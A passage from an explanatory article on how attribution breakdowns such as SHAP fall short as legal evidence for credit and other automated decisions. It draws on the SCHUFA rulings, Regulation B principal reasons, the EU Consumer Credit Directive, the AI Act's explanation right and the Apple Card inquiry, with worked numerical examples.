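Reversing the coefficients gives 6.8. Someone who sees only the 2 and the 8 can't tell whether a year without credit applications would help a lot or hardly at all.

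If SCHUFA answered a demand for weights with SHAP percentages, it would show how much each data type contributed to one person's score, but not how the bureau weighs the data types. The model's coefficients would show the weights directly and, combined with the person's own ratings, would also explain the individual score. If the model has no fixed coefficients, the bureau could report how a different rating for each data type would change the score, which is close to what the CJEU suggested. Whether German courts will insist on this is still open. Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* reports that if the Dresden court finds that the right exists, it must decide how far the explanation has to go.

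The Federal Court of Justice also found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague, so the claimants have to rewrite them. Rijo doesn't report a ruling on which technical meaning of "weight" applies. To avoid arguing over the meaning, a claimant could ask for the coefficient or points table, the ratings that went into the score, and the smallest change in each rating that would have moved the score to the next level.

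Rijo reports that the judges also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, a general figure that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. No bank receives this score, so it can hardly have determined whether a bank offered someone a contract.

### Did the score decide the contract?

Before the judgment, people had trouble proving that a score had caused a refusal. The bank would refer them to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA would reply that it had only supplied a probability and the bank had made the decision (Hubrig, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, 2026). The Federal Court of Justice has made the link easier to prove. Claimants need to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time (dpa-AFX, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). The court then presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can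 try to rebut the presumption, according to the advice article *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026).

This dispute is about what the bank did once it had the score, so the relevant evidence is the bank's own rule, in which the SCHUFA score is one factor among several. A breakdown of the score would not help, because it divides the score among SCHUFA's data types.

A tester can rerun the bank's decision with a higher score, and if the bank then approves the loan, the score made the difference. But a second refusal doesn't show that the score was irrelevant. Suppose a bank lends only to people with a score of at least 95 and a monthly income of at least €1,800, and an applicant has a score of 90 and an income of €1,500. The bank would still refuse if only the score or only the income were higher, so a tester who changed one factor at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

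The Shapley formula does better here. Use an approved applicant as the reference case, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Whichever of the two low figures comes in first turns the approval into a refusal, and the other then changes nothing. So

$$\phi_{\text{score}} = \phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The breakdown correctly shows that both factors counted against the applicant. A tester can learn this without averaging by comparing the four combinations of high and low figures. Neither calculation settles the legal question. SCHUFA could argue that the bank would have refused the loan anyway, and the applicant could reply that the bank treats every score below 95 as a reason to refuse. A court would have to decide which of these facts matters under the GDPR.

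Hubrig's main objection is that people get the deeper explanation only after a loan or a flat has fallen through. She thinks the right should let people control how others use their data, and that the judges have reduced it to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. German legislation partly meets this objection. A new provision in the Federal Data Protection Act governs credit scoring from 20 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), it requires SCHUFA to explain its methods transparently whether or not anyone has suffered a disadvantage. Hubrig still expects the judgments to matter, because their interpretation of the GDPR isn't specific to SCHUFA's old formula.

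### Two other European rights

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a separate right when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review. The right applies even if the lender didn't leave the decision entirely to a machine, which avoids some disputes about whether a score was decisive.

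The lender has to explain how the borrower's data led to the credit score and how the score led to the decision. A breakdown of the score may help with the first step. For the second, the borrower needs to know the threshold and whatever else the lender considered. If an employee looked at the file and could have overruled the score, the explanation should include how that employee used the score.

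Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems seriously affects them. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

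An organisation may well offer a ranked list of factors, which seems close to "the main elements of the decision" but would not explain the role of the system. Two hospitals could use the same model and show doctors the same list, while one treats an alert as an order and the other as a reminder. To tell them apart, a patient would need the hospitals' instructions to staff and figures on how often doctors overrule the model.

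### Principal reasons in American credit law

An attribution score is much better suited to showing what United States law requires lenders to disclose. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Many lenders use points systems, and the regulation's official commentary describes two ways to find the reasons under such a system. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either applicants who just passed or all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

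Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for credit history, and the pass mark is 65. The two comparisons give different answers:

| | Income | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 42 | 67 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 38 | 70 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 12 | 8 | 20 |

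The main reason is credit history on the first comparison and income on the second. The shortfalls are SHAP scores with the sign reversed, because the system adds the points together. As percentages, the largest would be "credit history 71%" and "income 60%". The application, the points system and the refusal are the same in both cases, and the commentary allows either answer.

The difference between the two comparisons might not matter much with only two factors, since the notice would probably include both, but with twenty it could determine which reasons the applicant sees. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help. A lender that gives four could therefore leave out a factor that ranks fifth on one comparison and second on the other, and might even choose the first comparison to avoid disclosing an embarrassing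 reason. If the notice identified the comparison group, the applicant would at least know what the ranking means.

Neither version is good advice about what to change. The applicant needs 15 more points. Raising the "credit history" score to 42, the average of those who just passed, would bring the total to only 62, and the lender would refuse again. Raising the "income" score to 32, the average of all applicants, would also give 62. The principal reasons show where the applicant scored lower than other people, but a counterfactual explanation would be needed to show what changes would lead to approval.

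The reasons don't show the weights in the points system either. If the lender awards up to 40 points for income and up to 60 for credit history, credit history can change the total more, whichever comparison group the lender uses for the notice. Regulation B only requires the lender to name the factors, not to give their weights, and the commentary doesn't require it to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. The lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

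### From points to complex models

The commentary also requires the reasons to relate to factors the lender actually scored. Conditional filling could rank an applicant's postcode among the top four reasons even if the model doesn't use postcodes. A notice based on that ranking would be false, so independent filling fits this requirement better.

The sign of a score matters for the same reason. If a lender ranked factors only by the size of their scores, its notice to the applicant with an income rating of 70 would give the factor that helped her most as the main reason for the refusal. Software for these notices should discard the factors that counted in the applicant's favour before it ranks the rest.

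The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in Circular 2022-03 that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to understand. It noted that explanations computed after a decision approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item from a standard list of reasons when that item doesn't accurately describe their actual reason. Both circulars were guidance, which an agency can withdraw much more easily than a regulation. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on them, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

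To validate its explanations, the lender would have to test the named reasons as well as check that the software ran correctly. It could take the refused applicants, set each named reason to the level typical of people who just passed, and measure how much the output improves, then do the same for factors the notices left out. If the omitted factors regularly make a bigger difference, the notices don't name the principal reasons. For Alice, whose top three factors changed between runs of the same software, the lender would also need a rule for near-ties, such as listing every factor whose score is within the sampling error of the fourth.

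### The Apple Card inquiry

Discrimination complaints usually concern a group rather than the one applicant that a list of principal reasons covers. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs Bank, which issued the card, and published its findings in March 2021.

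The investigators analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, read the bank's policies and records, and interviewed people who had complained. They used the statistical analysis to test whether women did worse than men with similar credit characteristics. The Department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, but it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

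The individual cases had a smaller role. The bank could identify the factors it had considered for the applicants who had complained, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. The Department found these consistent with the bank's lending policy. The Department also explained why spouses who share their finances can get different credit limits. For example, one spouse may have been only an authorised user of the other's credit card and so have a thinner credit history.

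A breakdown could have helped with reviewing individual cases. It might have shown Hansson's wife, for example, that a short credit history lowered her limit. But it couldn't have shown whether the system put women in general at a disadvantage, because each factor in her breakdown might be legitimate even if it did.

How one compares the groups matters a great deal as well. Take again the lender whose model ignores gender but penalises part-time work, now with invented figures:

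| | Full-time applicants | Approved | Part-time applicants | Approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 600 (75%) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 70% |
| Women | 400 | 300 (75%) | 600 | 300 (50%) | 60% |

An investigator who compares men and women with the same working hours finds no difference in approval rates. Without that adjustment, women's approval rate is 10 percentage points lower. Both results are correct. The first is strong evidence that the lender treats men and women who work the same hours alike, but it does not show whether the lender is justified in penalising part-time work.

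To answer that, an investigator would want to know whether part-time workers default more often than others with similar incomes and existing debts, and whether another rule would predict defaults about as well with a smaller gap. These questions concern the lender's data and alternatives, and the law determines who has to answer them. Not every anti-discrimination statute covers disparate impact, so a finding that decides a case under one statute may be irrelevant under another.

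The Apple Card findings have a similar limit. Comparing applicants with similar credit characteristics assumes that those characteristics are a fair basis for lending. If women have thinner credit histories because banks used to put accounts in their husbands' names, a lender that treats similar histories alike can still perpetuate that disadvantage. The investigation settled only whether there was evidence of a legal violation, not whether women and men have equal access to credit.

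### When safety is said to come first

A claim that one factor outweighed another could arise after an accident. Suppose the dispatch system uses the rule 0.8 *S* + 0.2 *E* and sends a van along an icy road with *S* = 60 and *E* = 90, and the van injures a pedestrian. The only other route that morning had *S* = 72 and *E* = 40. The pedestrian's lawyer argues that the company put speed before safety. The company produces the breakdown of the chosen route, with the usual averages of 90 for safety and 50 for efficiency as the reference:

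$$\phi_S = 0.8 \times (60 - 90) = -24 \qquad \phi_E = 0.2 \times (90 - 50) = 8$$

Without the signs, the display is "safety 75%, efficiency 25%", but the 75% only reflects how dangerous the road was.

Compared with the other available route, the chosen route lost 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points on safety and gained 0.2 × 50 = 10 points on efficiency, so it won by 0.4. Efficiency outweighed safety in this choice, but the company can still truthfully say that its system gives up four points of efficiency for one point of safety. The lawyer and the company are talking about different things, which a judge who heard only that "safety has four times the weight" could easily miss.

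Whether a rate of 4 is careful enough depends on how much more likely an accident is on a road rated 60 than on one rated 72, and on how many minutes 50 points of efficiency save. The court could not learn this from either figure and would need accident records and expert evidence. It might also ask why the company had set no minimum safety rating, which could have excluded both routes and meant the van was not sent out.

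### Keeping the system that made the decision

All these tests require the system as it was on the day of the decision. The SCHUFA claimants are still arguing in 2026 about information they received in 2023. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score, which Hubrig reports is based on twelve criteria, and dpa-AFX reports that SCHUFA plans to abolish the old one by the end of 2028. The new score may be easier to follow, but it can't explain a refusal a bank based on the old one.

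A company that expects to defend its decisions should keep a copy of each version of the model, the inputs as recorded at the time, the thresholds, and any rules that staff applied afterwards. If it gave people attribution breakdowns, it should also keep the software settings and the sample of reference cases, because another sample might produce a different ranking of factors. A company that uses an outside supplier's language model may be unable to keep a copy of it. It can keep the exact prompt and answer, but it can't rerun the decision once the supplier has withdrawn that version.

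An auditor who reproduces an old breakdown from these records confirms only that the company honestly reported its software's output. To answer the legal question, the auditor should use the same records to run new cases that they choose themselves.

Time limits can be handled as they are for any other evidence, by asking early, when there is more to test. An applicant can help by keeping the refusal letter, the date and a copy of the application. For a SCHUFA score, these documents can also show that the refusal came soon after the bank received the score.

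### Claims and the evidence they need

The last claim in the table is the hardest to establish because it is negative. An investigator may find no influence of gender in the cases and combinations of factors they test, but they can't test every combination that might act as a proxy for gender.

| Claim | How a breakdown can fail | Evidence that would meet the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The system used this factor | Conditional filling can give a score to an unused factor, and a factor at its average can score zero although the system uses it | The list of inputs, and tests that change the factor alone and together with others |
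| The factor was decisive | The scores explain a distance from a reference output and leave out the threshold and any later human decision | A rerun of the archived system, including its thresholds, with the factor changed alone and in combination, and records of what staff did with the output |
| The factor outweighed another | The percentages depend on the reference cases and may hide which factor counted against the decision | For one decision, the signed differences between the options actually available; for the system in general, break-even tests over the relevant range |
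| A protected trait played no part | The trait may be missing from the inputs or score zero while a proxy carries its effect | Outcomes for each group with and without adjustment for other factors, tests of likely proxies, and evidence on whether the factors used are justified |
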